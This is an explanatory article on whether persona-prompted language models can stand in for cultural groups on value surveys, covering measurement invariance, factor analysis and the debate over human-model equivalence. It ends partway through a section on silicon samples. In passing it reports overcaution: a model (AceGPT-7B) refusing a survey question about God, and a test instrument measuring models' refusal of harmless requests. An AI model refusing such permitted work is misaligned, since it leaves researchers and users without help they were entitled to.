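# Can persona prompts stand in for cultural groups when value surveys are not equivalent across cultures?

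## Value surveys, persona prompts and the idea of measurement equivalence

Social scientists measure people's values by asking fixed sets of questions and turning the answers into scores for a person or a country. AI researchers now put the same questions to large language models. They often add a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated traits such as country, age, sex or religion, and then treat the answers as a stand-in for the values of real people with those traits. When the main or only trait is a country or culture, the technique is called cultural prompting.

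In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) use a prompt template that tells the model it is an average human being, born in a given country and living there. One of their questions asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very important). In 2018, 1,161 of 1,200 Egyptian respondents chose 10, and the valid answers averaged 9.96, according to IHSN's *Importance of God (Q164)* (2023), an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network. If a model given the Egyptian version of the prompt replied "10", it would miss the Egyptian average by 0.04 of a point.

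Answers about happiness are less lopsided. In the same survey, 6.4% of Egyptians called themselves very happy, 65.2% quite happy, 22.8% not very happy and 5.5% not at all happy. World Database of Happiness' *European/World Values Survey (2021)* gives the mean as 2.73, with 4 for "very happy". The prompt used by Tao and colleagues has 1 for "very happy", so a researcher has to reverse one scale before comparing the two. A model that always replies "quite happy" would be about a quarter of a point from the average, but none of its replies would represent the more than one in four Egyptians who are unhappy.

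Even if the model's answers match those of the people it is meant to represent, there are two possible problems. First, a 10 for God's importance may reflect a different strength of belief in Egypt than in Sweden, which would make the comparison between the two countries unsound even without a model. Survey researchers say a questionnaire has measurement equivalence, or invariance, when the same answer reflects the same underlying value in every group. Second, the model may arrive at its 10 in a way that has little to do with how Egyptians arrive at theirs. Human-model equivalence holds when the questionnaire works the same way on the prompted model as on the people it is meant to represent.

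### The questionnaires

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a repeated survey of social, political, economic, religious and cultural values. The Center for Political Studies, which runs the American part, reports on its page *World Values Survey (WVS)* that the survey has run since 1981 in over 120 countries. An eighth wave began in January 2024, but researchers who test models mostly use the seventh, from 2017 to 2022, which has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. The questions have many formats. In one, respondents choose between saying that most people can be trusted and saying that you need to be very careful in dealing with people.

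The Inglehart-Welzel map, devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, uses ten of the questions to place countries on two axes. These ten cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the aims a country should have, and the qualities children should learn. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. The World Values Survey Association's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes this second axis as people's autonomy from kinship obligations in planning their lives, and reports that countries' relative positions have stayed remarkably stable since the early 1980s.

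To compute the map, Tao and colleagues standardised the individual answers and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of answers that capture the most variation between people. The first two sums capture 39% of it. After a fixed rescaling, each country's point is the average score of its respondents. To place a model on the map, the researchers standardise its ten answers with the human means and standard deviations, then apply the same weights and rescaling. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) uses the same method. The method therefore applies one set of weights to 107 countries and every model, without checking whether the questions work the same way in all of them.

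Egypt has no point on the map of Tao and colleagues. At least one of the ten questions has no valid answers there, apparently the one on homosexuality. The variable list in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) shows that the 2018 Egyptian file has items on whether abortion, divorce and suicide are justifiable, but none on homosexuality.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz started from a theory of values, which he defines as broad goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. He arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, express similar motives, while acting on one value tends to hinder those on the opposite side. Since the circle is continuous, researchers can divide it into fewer or more values. Schwartz first divided it into ten and later into nineteen (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014, *Comparing results of an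 exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*).

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* introduces four questionnaires. In the oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate values directly as guiding principles in their lives. The others are forms of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which people read short descriptions of someone and say how similar that person is to them. For example, the newest form measures self-direction with items such as "Freedom to choose what he does is important to him." The original PVQ has 40 items. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version, and a 57-item form has three items for each of nineteen values. According to the scoring key that GESIS publishes, the 21-item version measures nine of its ten values with only two items each and universalism with three.

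The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede developed the Values Survey Module, which scores countries on six dimensions of culture and is available for download from his *VSM 2013* page. In a typical item from the *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (Geert Hofstede BV, 2013), respondents rate how important it would be, in an ideal job, to have enough time for their personal or home life.

### How a persona prompt is built, and what it is for

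*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) built its prompts from six traits of real WVS respondents: region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. One prompt describes a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum in Egypt who has higher education and considers himself lower middle class. It tells the model to answer from his perspective and to convince others, who will read the choice, that it came from the persona. The prompt then asks whether society should change by revolution, improve by gradual reform, or defend itself against subversion, and tells the model to reply with only the number of an option. The instruction to convince readers favours an answer that looks typical of such a man, which need not be the answer he gave.

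Personas vary widely in detail. Tao and colleagues name only the country. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) takes eight sociodemographic attributes from each American respondent. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses 31 attributes, 21 of them the respondent's own answers to the short Schwartz questionnaire. Greco and colleagues instead combined levels of ten cultural variables, such as religiosity and national pride, in all 93,312 possible ways and had a language model invent a person to fit each combination.

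*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) compares four conditions that differ only in how the prompt describes the respondent: a generic human, a country, a sociodemographic persona and a persona described by values. This comparison can separate the effect of naming a country from the effect of the rest of the description.

Persona prompts also vary in wording and format. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) presents personas as interview transcripts, as descriptions addressed to "you", and as first-person text. One set-up in *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) describes a Saudi or American respondent in the third person and has the model predict which answer that person would choose, whereas the other formats have it answer as the persona.

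A model's answers also vary because it picks its words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Tao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and averaged over ten rewordings of the persona. AlKhamissi and colleagues paraphrased each question four ways, drew five replies to each paraphrase at a temperature of 0.7, and took the majority answer.

Researchers use these prompts either to assess a model or to steer it. To assess a model, they compute an alignment score, which measures how close its answers are to those of a human group. AlKhamissi and colleagues compute a hard score, the share of answers that exactly match the real respondent's, and a soft score, which gives partial credit on ordered scales. The partial credit is 1 minus the ratio of the distance between the two answers to the largest distance the scale allows, so an answer one step off on a four-point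 question scores 0.67. They also paired 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans who shared every trait but region, and dropped the questions on which a pair agreed so that the score would depend on distinguishing the two countries. GPT-3.5 had a soft score of 48.6% for the Egyptians and 64.9% for the Americans.

Steering uses the same words for a different purpose. Tao and colleagues recommend cultural prompting to users who want output closer to their own culture, and they measure success by the distance between a country and its simulated counterpart on the Inglehart-Welzel map. With GPT-4o, the prompt cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance for Finland, which the unprompted model had matched almost perfectly, rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Steering also requires more from the questionnaire than assessment does, because someone in Amman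 who uses the prompt presumably wants help with a task such as writing an email, not a position on the map.

### The measurement model

An alignment score takes the human answers at face value. Psychometricians, who study how tests and questionnaires measure, treat an answer as a mixture:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The underlying value is what the researcher wants to know and cannot observe. The loading says how strongly the answer responds to it. The intercept is the answer to expect from someone whose underlying value is zero, and the error covers everything peculiar to that person and that question. Menold, Biddle and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, write this for person *i* in group *j* as

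Yᵢⱼ = τⱼ + Λⱼηᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where the letter *j* on the intercept τ and the loading Λ means that both may differ from one group to the next.

For example, suppose the loading is 1 in two countries, but the intercept is 2 in one and 3 in the other. Two people who hold the value equally strongly, at level 5, will on average answer 7 and 8. A researcher who compares raw averages will report a one-point cultural difference that does not exist. Now suppose the intercepts are equal, but the loadings are 1 and 0.5. A two-unit difference in the value between two people in the same country will appear as two points in the first country and one point in the second, so the second will look more uniform than it is.

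Measurement equivalence has three levels, each including the one before. Configural invariance requires the same factor structure in every group, meaning that the same questions belong to the same underlying values. Researchers can then compare structure, but not numbers. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which give the underlying value the same unit in every group, so researchers can also compare how it varies and how it correlates with other things. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and only then can researchers compare means, as in the statement "Egyptians are more traditional than Swedes".

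The scheme extends fairly easily to a language model. A researcher can treat a set of simulated Egyptians as one more group and test whether its loadings and intercepts equal those of real Egyptians.

### Multigroup confirmatory factor analysis

The standard test for measurement equivalence is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* applies it to data from 60 countries in the sixth wave of the WVS, where respondents rated from 1 to 10 how essential various features are to democracy. Three questions, on free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women, should reflect a liberal understanding of democracy.

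The analyst first specifies which questions belong to which factor, the statistical name for the underlying value. A factor has no natural unit, so the analyst sets one, for instance by fixing the loading of the elections question at 1. Next the analyst fits this model in each country separately, with loadings and intercepts free, and checks whether it reproduces the correlations in the data and whether every question loads well on its factor. If so, configural invariance holds. With only three questions on one factor, the model fits any data perfectly, so the analyst can detect problems only from the size and sign of the loadings.

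Then the analyst forces the loadings to be equal across countries and fits the model again. The fit always gets somewhat worse, because the model has fewer free parameters. If it gets only slightly worse, metric invariance holds, and the analyst forces the intercepts to be equal too and checks the fit again.

The result depends on what counts as "slightly". A chi-square test can assess the difference, but with tens of thousands of respondents it flags trivial discrepancies, so most researchers rely on fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the questions are unrelated. A CFI of 1 is perfect, and researchers usually accept values above 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity and should stay below about 0.08. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR)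 is the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies.

The most popular rule for testing equal loadings, or metric invariance, comes from the methodologist Fang Fang Chen. Under this rule, researchers reject metric invariance when the CFI falls by more than 0.01, the RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 and the SRMR rises by more than 0.03. Chen derived the rule from simulations with two groups. For surveys with more than ten groups, Rutkowski and Svetina proposed tolerating a CFI drop of 0.02 and an RMSEA rise of 0.03, so a scale can fail Chen's rule and pass theirs.

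Scalar invariance often fails when there are many countries. The analyst can drop the worst questions or the most deviant countries, which reduces coverage, or accept partial invariance, which lets the loadings and intercepts that don't fit vary between countries and keeps the rest equal. Researchers disagree on how many must stay equal. One common rule requires half the questions on a factor, while Cieciuch and colleagues require two.

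### Approximate invariance and the alignment method

Exact equality is a strict requirement, and small differences between countries may do no harm. Approximate invariance allows for them with a Bayesian model, in which each country's deviation from the average loading or intercept has a prior distribution centred on zero with a small variance. A variance of 0.01 means that the analyst expects 95% of deviations to lie within about 0.2 of zero; at 0.05, they are expected to lie within about 0.44. Early simulations suggested that 0.05 was safe for comparing means, but later ones suggested a limit between 0.005 and 0.01. The analyst fits the model with several variances and compares the results, usually by the deviance information criterion, where lower is better, and the posterior predictive p-value, which should exceed 0.05. The method works best when deviations are small and cancel out, and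 a few very different countries can bias the means of the rest. It is also more lenient than exact tests. On the same data from eight countries, exact tests had supported scalar invariance for 10 of Schwartz's 19 values, while Cieciuch and colleagues found approximate invariance for all 19.

The alignment method, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014, estimates usable country means without requiring the data to pass an equivalence test first. It starts from the configural model, in which all loadings and intercepts can differ between countries. It then searches for the country means and variances that minimize the total difference in loadings and intercepts, favoring a few large differences over many medium-sized ones. The output includes the share of loadings and intercepts that still differ significantly, and methodologists have proposed 20%, 25% and 29% as the maximum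 acceptable share. If the share is higher, the analyst can run a simulation that treats the estimates as true, generates artificial data from them, and tests whether the method recovers the means with a correlation of at least about 0.98. The liberal democracy scale passed this check even though up to 55% of countries deviated on an intercept. However, the simulation only tests whether the method would find the right means if its own estimates were correct, not whether those estimates are correct.

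All these procedures assume that the underlying value produces the answers, so questions about the same value should correlate. In a formative index, however, the questions jointly define the concept and need not correlate, much as income and schooling can both count towards social status. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* treats a second WVS scale as formative. The scale combines the beliefs that in a democracy religious authorities interpret the laws, the army takes over from an incompetent government, and people obey their rulers. The article argues that factor analysis is the wrong test for such a scale, and that researchers should instead check whether the scores correlate as theory predicts with things outside the questionnaire. Welzel and Inglehart have championed this approach. It matters most for Welzel's emancipative values index, which combines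 twelve WVS items on autonomy, choice, equality and voice.

### Why equivalence fails

Sometimes the concept itself differs between cultures, and rewording the questions can't fix that. A questionnaire written by Western researchers may leave out part of what a value means elsewhere, or split what people there regard as a single concept.

Translation is a more mundane cause and probably a common one. Geert Hofstede's site posts translations of the Values Survey Module sent in by other researchers, and he states that they appear without quality control. If a word in one question is slightly stronger in Arabic than in English, that question's intercept shifts while the others stay the same.

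Samples and interview methods also differ between countries. The eight-country data on Schwartz's values came from volunteers whose average age was 19.5 in New Zealand and 42.3 in Finland, so a difference between those two countries could reflect age rather than culture. WVS samples are far better, but the way people are surveyed varies by country. In the seventh wave, according to GESIS, Egyptians answered an interviewer face to face, Americans answered online or by telephone, and Japanese answered by post. People may well give an interviewer different answers about God or abortion than they would write on a form at home.

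Last, people have habits in how they use an answer scale, whatever the question, which survey researchers call response styles. A habit of agreeing adds something to every answer, which shifts the intercepts and breaks scalar invariance. A habit of choosing extremes spreads the answers apart, which changes the loadings and breaks metric invariance. But if agreeing raises the answers to all the questions on a factor in proportion to their loadings, the analysis cannot distinguish the habit from a higher level of the value, and the scale passes the invariance test.

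Anchoring vignettes are meant to detect such habits. Respondents rate their own situation and the same set of short descriptions of fictional people, so that a researcher can see what each respondent means by "good" or "bad". Menold and colleagues tried them with refugees in Germany who rated their experience of health care, 183 in English and 121 in Arabic. Without the vignettes, every level of equivalence between the two languages failed. After the researchers used the vignettes to rescale the answers, configural and metric invariance held, and so did scalar invariance when they treated the answers as ordered categories. Adjusting for the refugees' sociodemographic traits instead brought no such improvement. Vignettes make a survey longer, and a full set for the seven questions would have required 35 of them.

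## The view that equivalence must be shown first

Some AI researchers, drawing on psychometrics, hold that a persona cannot represent a group on a questionnaire until someone has shown that the questionnaire works the same way for everyone involved. On this view, even if a prompted model gives the same answers as Egyptians, the researcher still needs separate evidence that those answers reflect Egyptian values, because the scores alone do not reveal a failure of equivalence.

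### The chain of inference

Anyone who uses a persona prompt to steer a model relies on a chain with four parts:

the group's values → the group's answers → the persona's answers → the model's behaviour

The user in Amman wants help with an email. Jordanians have values about matters such as deference to elders, and the answers of those who took part in the WVS reflect these values more or less well. The prompted model gives similar answers to the same questions. It then writes the email, which the user hopes will show the deference a Jordanian reader would expect. An alignment score measures only how closely the model's answers match the survey answers.

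Researchers who use survey answers to compare the values of different groups need the survey to be equivalent across those groups. Most uses of personas involve such a comparison, including any that place countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Researchers don't need equivalence if they only want to know whether a persona gives Jordanian answers to Jordanian questions.

A researcher needs human-model equivalence to infer anything beyond the persona's answers. Suppose a 4 from a Jordanian reflects a firm commitment, while a 4 from the model reflects a tendency to pick the second-highest option. The answers match, but the match doesn't help predict what the model will write in the email. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) makes a similar point, describing the invariance problem as arising twice when a synthetic respondent answers a translated questionnaire, since the model learned mainly from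 English and the survey is in Lithuanian.

Inferring a model's behaviour from its test scores requires separate evidence. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found that the scores did not predict what the models did in tasks such as writing reference letters.

### Unequal intercepts: a worked example

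A group's average answer follows from the measurement model. In the notation of Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, it is μ = ν + Λα, or in words:

average answer = intercept + loading × average value

Suppose groups A and B hold a value equally strongly, with an average of 0 in each, and the loading is 0.5 in both. The intercept is 3.0 in A but 3.5 in B, perhaps because the translator chose a milder word that people in B agree with more readily. The average answers are then 3.0 in A and 3.5 in B.

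A researcher adjusts a persona of B until its average answer matches B's average of 3.5. She interprets this number on A's scale, perhaps because psychologists developed the questionnaire in A, so she solves 3.5 = 3.0 + 0.5 × value and gets 1. The persona of B seems to hold the value one unit more strongly than people in A, although the two groups do not differ. If the value is normally distributed in A with a standard deviation of 1, this result places the average member of B above about 84% of A. A better model would not help, because the error was already in the human answers, which the persona reproduced accurately.

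A real difference can also disappear. If B's average value were −1, its average answer would be 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0, the same as A's. Leitgöb and colleagues warn of both errors and cite an earlier review which found that only a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences checked for them.

### How errors can cancel

So far the persona has only copied B's average, but it may also have its own intercept. Suppose the model uses the answer scale as people in A do, whatever country the prompt names, because most of its training text came from A. The table compares three possible personas of B with the real groups. For a persona, "value" means the strength of the value it portrays, which would also show in the rest of its output. The loading is 0.5 throughout.

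| | Value | Intercept | Average answer | Distance from B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in A | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| People in B | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Accurate persona of B | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Exaggerated persona of B | 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Agreeable persona of B | −1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 |

The human scale adds half a point to B's answers that has nothing to do with the value. The exaggerated persona matches those answers perfectly because it portrays the value too strongly, which adds the same half point. The agreeable persona also matches them perfectly, because its habit of agreeing makes up for portraying the value too weakly. The only persona that portrays B correctly has the worst alignment score of the three, so a researcher who chose among the prompts by that score would discard it. If the model's behaviour follows the portrayed value, its emails would then express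 the value a full unit too strongly or too weakly.

A perfect match therefore does not establish equivalence between A and B or between B and its persona. An average answer gives one equation with three unknowns (intercept, loading and value), so infinitely many combinations fit it. More questions help if the errors differ between questions, but a habit of agreeing can shift all the answers. The example shows only that these failures can occur despite a good score, and evidence is needed to determine how often they do.

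### The argument applied to language models

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply this reasoning to models. The researchers found that models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, for example that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. When models answered a personality questionnaire under prompts that described different personas, their answers did not sort into the five factors found in people's answers. The researchers concluded that the test was not equivalent between people and models. The personas had traits such as a love of hiking, not nationalities, so the result applies to cultural prompting only by analogy.

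The same four researchers, joined by Olawale Salaudeen, later turned the finding into a general demand in *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle begins "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests". They compare using human tests on AI to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot is dead. They argue that a psychological test is calibrated on a particular population. Its developers try out questions on a sample, estimate the loadings, drop the questions that don't work and repeat. The calibration doesn't apply to respondents from outside that population, so it has to be redone for them.

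They take their definition of invariance from the psychometrician William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answer, ξ the underlying trait and g the group, and F gives the distribution of answers. The equation requires respondents with the same level y of the trait to have the same distribution of answers in every group. If a Swede, an Egyptian and a prompted model are equally religious, their expected answers should be the same.

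Sühr and colleagues are especially critical of studies that compare averages. In one human sample, the average scores on the five personality traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that always picks the same option can also score near that range, because the scoring reverses the answers to oppositely worded questions. The researchers call similar averages "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a shared latent trait". In their example, the statement that one is inventive and finds clever ways to do things had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 among 470 people but 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% in the model's. This evidence is weak, since it concerns one statement and one old model without a persona, and the researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 questions because the model's answers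 to them never varied.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) has much broader data, from 56 language models. It adds a term for response style to the measurement model. Response style is a bias towards one end of the scale, and the term works like a personal intercept. Oppositely worded questions make it possible to estimate this term. For example, people who agree that they worry about things tend to disagree that they keep their cool. Across the neuroticism questions, the correlation between the two kinds of answer was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among language models. The bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between language models on the five personality traits, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. It was weaker in proprietary models, though still above the human level overall.

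These are the shifted intercepts of the agreeable persona. However, the models were not given personas, and a persona prompt might reduce or increase the bias. Meyer and colleagues also note that many widely used questionnaires have few or no oppositely worded questions, which makes the problem impossible to detect from the answers.

Before asking whether a survey is equivalent across cultures, researchers need to know whether a model's answers are stable enough to interpret. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions of the Inglehart-Welzel map to 12 models. For each model and question, they added the variation across random seeds to the variation across 30 wordings of the prompt, and divided the sum by the spread between models. This ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model, Mistral-7B,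 by 2.41 units on the map, whereas cultural prompting had brought GPT-4o closer to the average country by only 0.85. A weakness of the ratio is that it treats differences between models as the signal, so models that share a cultural position will look noisy even if each is fairly consistent.

Most of this work concerns the step from people to models, but *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) also addresses the human survey data. It cites evidence that WVS value scores are not comparable outside advanced post-industrial democracies, and notes that this affects their use in assessing alignment.

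### What these researchers want instead

In the position paper, Sühr and colleagues call for tests designed for AI. Researchers would look for the dimensions along which models differ, write questions about those dimensions, and calibrate the questions on models. The paper leaves several problems open, including the unsettled question of whether a model is an individual or a population. This question matters a great deal for personas because a thousand simulated Egyptians could be a sample of a thousand respondents or one respondent answering a thousand times, and a factor analysis makes sense only in the first case.

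Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls for "computational analogs" of psychological concepts, which keep a concept's role in a theory but drop the assumption of a human mechanism behind it. For research that simulates people, he sets a standard that is easier to apply. The model must reproduce the distribution of human answers or the effects found in human experiments, and the match must hold across changes to the prompt format, the task and the human comparison population. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives similar practical advice. Its suggestions include paraphrasing human questions, because a model may have seen the originals in training, and removing content that presupposes a body or a life history.

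Tests made for AI cannot show whether a persona resembles a human group unless people have answered them too. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) presents models with 224 scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action, to measure where a model stands between sacred and secular values and between obedience and emancipation. Researchers can use the scenarios to rank 20 models against each other, but not to tell whether a persona resembles Egyptians, because no people have answered them.

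A test designed for language models also doesn't guarantee a link to behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors that were highly reliable and reappeared when he split the data. But when 151 people rated what the models wrote, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves.

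### The objection that almost nothing passes

The main objection is that requiring equivalence first would rule out most cross-cultural research, with or without AI. Leitgöb and colleagues, who favour testing for invariance, concede that survey data rarely support it in full. Didenko and colleagues point out that the emancipative values index fails the test across countries, and that Welzel, who developed the index, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. It seems odd to hold simulated Egyptians to a standard that survey responses from real Egyptians and Swedes do not meet.

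*The mismeasure of culture* traces the standard to high-stakes decisions about individuals, where someone can lose a place because of an unfair question. Comparisons between societies, the article argues, usually rest on different assumptions. It proposes checking scores against other measures instead, as Welzel and Inglehart do. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt used data on social and political trust from 546,954 respondents in 39 European Social Survey countries. He found that countries' simple composite scores were practically indistinguishable from scores based on approximate invariance. This suggests that simple scores can be good enough for comparing trust in those countries. But both sets of scores come from the same answers, so an error that affects all the questions alike could distort both.

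Defenders of the requirement reply that it need not be so strict. Under partial invariance, two questions with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough. Suppose the questionnaire in the worked example has two more questions on which A and B share an intercept of 3.0. Both groups will average 3.0 on these, and the analyst can conclude that the value does not differ and that the extra half point on the original question comes from its wording. Some studies have found two such questions insufficient, but Leitgöb and colleagues report that a detailed simulation study in 2019 found partial invariance adequate under various conditions. Approximate invariance is another option, though they add that no method can solve every problem and that researchers must sometimes conclude that the groups are not comparable. *The mismeasure of culture* rejects both compromises and argues for accepting non-invariance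 openly.

Some scales do pass tests of equivalence. Hopwood, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures*, gave a five-item scale to 1,912 speakers of Khoekhoe, Oshiwambo and English. One item, about changing almost nothing if one could live one's life over, puzzled many respondents and had a loading near zero among Oshiwambo speakers. Without it, metric and scalar invariance held across all three groups. However, the RMSEA in two of the groups was 0.12 and 0.13, well above the 0.08 the researchers had set as a sign of good fit. They found the faulty item by testing the scale, whereas a comparison of raw totals would have left it in.

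The looser standard could apply to personas too. A researcher would need to correctly identify at least two questions that have the same loadings and intercepts for the personas and the people they represent. If a model's tendency to agree raised every answer by the same amount, no such questions would exist. But if the loadings were equal, the test would not detect the problem, as can also happen with people who share this tendency.

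## The view that personas need only predict survey answers

Many people who simulate surveys want only to predict the answers, which is a more modest goal than measuring values. A ministry may want to know what share of Jordanians would say that divorce is never justifiable, or a company may want to test a questionnaire before paying for interviews. They want a percentage that a survey could observe directly. If a persona prompt reproduces that percentage, they don't need the question to measure the same underlying value in Jordan as in Sweden.

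A forecaster needs to predict only the answer, without working out the intercept, loading and value behind it. If the Arabic wording of a question raises every answer by half a point, a researcher measuring values has to remove that half point, but a forecaster has to keep it because Jordanians will be answering the Arabic question. In the worked example of groups A and B, a forecaster would therefore be right to prefer the exaggerated and agreeable personas to the accurate one.

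Equivalence would not guarantee accurate predictions anyway, so anyone who cares about accuracy has to check it directly. *Measurement invariance versus selection invariance* describes a test that works identically in two groups and accepts people who score above a cut-off. If one group has a higher average on the trait, and the trait varies equally within both groups, the test will accept a larger share of the suitable people in the higher group and reject a larger share of the unsuitable people in the lower one.

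Some survey researchers hold a similar view, that a measure of values should be judged by how it relates to things outside the questionnaire. *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) defends this view with the example of emancipative values, whose components may not correlate at all among individuals even though country scores are strongly related to other national characteristics. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply to a 2021 restatement of this position and call several of its key arguments conceptually and statistically incorrect. Someone who only wants to predict survey answers doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides are trying to measure values.

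### One question, one country, one language version

The argument holds fully for one question, in one country, in one language version. The language version matters because translation can change what a question asks. For *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers to compare local WVS questionnaires with the English one. The English version has the statement "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer", but the Vietnamese version is about a mother who spends too much time working. Many people could reject the first statement and accept the second. The mistranslation does no harm if the model is given the Vietnamese wording, because it can still forecast the Vietnamese answers perfectly. But if the model is given the English wording, even a perfect forecast of how Vietnamese people would answer it will look wrong when compared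 with their answers to the Vietnamese version.

Small changes in wording also affect the models' answers. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, had refused the original question. The reworded question was the least stable of their ten. When they restored the survey's wording, the question's median ratio of noise to differences between models fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

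A test shows how well a model predicts only if the test data do not overlap with its training data, a condition that *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) calls "no training leakage". The WVS publishes its results and many articles repeat them, so a model may reproduce the Jordanian figure from its training data instead of predicting it. A researcher who wants only that figure can look it up. She needs a model for questions that nobody has asked yet, and a good score on published questions may overstate how well the model will do on new ones.

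Ludwig and colleagues classify simulating survey respondents as a measurement task that needs a small sample of real answers. They argue that simulated people can amplify such a sample but not fully replace it. For example, if the personas of 200 interviewed Jordanians agree with a statement eight percentage points more often than the Jordanians themselves, a researcher can subtract eight points from the estimate for everyone else. Without the interviews, she would not know the size or direction of the error. So even a researcher who only wants to predict survey answers needs some human data for each new question.

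### Where equivalence returns

A researcher who adds up survey answers and names the total has begun to measure values. Forecasting the total is still harmless, because it is an observable number. But the Inglehart-Welzel map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so many different sets of answers end up at the same point. A persona of Jordan could overstate the importance of God and offset that error by overstating tolerance of abortion. Its distance from Jordan on the map could then be zero even though it got both answers wrong. Calling Jordan's point more "traditional" than Sweden's also requires assuming that the questions work the same way in both countries.

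Comparing alignment scores between countries raises the same problem. Suppose a persona misses the average answer by half a point in each of two countries, and the question has a loading of 1 in the first country and 0.5 in the second. That miss is half a unit of the underlying value in the first country and a whole unit in the second. The two countries get the same alignment score, even though the persona's error on the underlying value is twice as large in the second.

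Kazemi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo 94 WVS questions for 21 pairs of country and language, and compared each answer with the average of the people interviewed in that language. They kept questions whose wording differed between countries, reasoning that the model had to match only the answers from the country concerned. That reasoning was sound, but they then compared error rates across the 21 pairs, which does require the questions to be alike. They found that the amount of online text in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison also depends on the scoring rule, which counts an error when the model is off by at least half of the human average. A forecast of 6 is an error if people average 4 but not if they average 8, so countries where people choose low numbers will have more errors. The error rate was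 more than five times as high for the languages with the least online text as for those with the most. Differences in wording probably don't explain a gap that large, but they make the 44% and 72% hard to interpret.

The third case is steering, where the user in Amman wants an email and no survey has asked Jordanians to write one. If the model's writing follows the value it portrays, the exaggerated persona will write the wrong email even though it forecasts the survey well. A defender of the practical view could consistently reply that the researcher should forecast emails instead, by comparing the model's drafts with those that Jordanians write or prefer. This would avoid any claim about underlying values, but it would also make the survey answers unnecessary. Tao and colleagues themselves warn that a model's survey answers may not predict its behaviour, even though people's WVS answers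 correlate with how they behave.

### From simulated voters to simulated countries

The method began with American elections. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, took thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies and wrote a short first-person backstory for each, covering traits such as race, age, ideology and party. They gave the backstories to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and recorded how likely it was to complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for..." with each candidate's name. They called the result a silicon sample. Internet text does not represent the electorate, so they took the mix of backstories from the survey:

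P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

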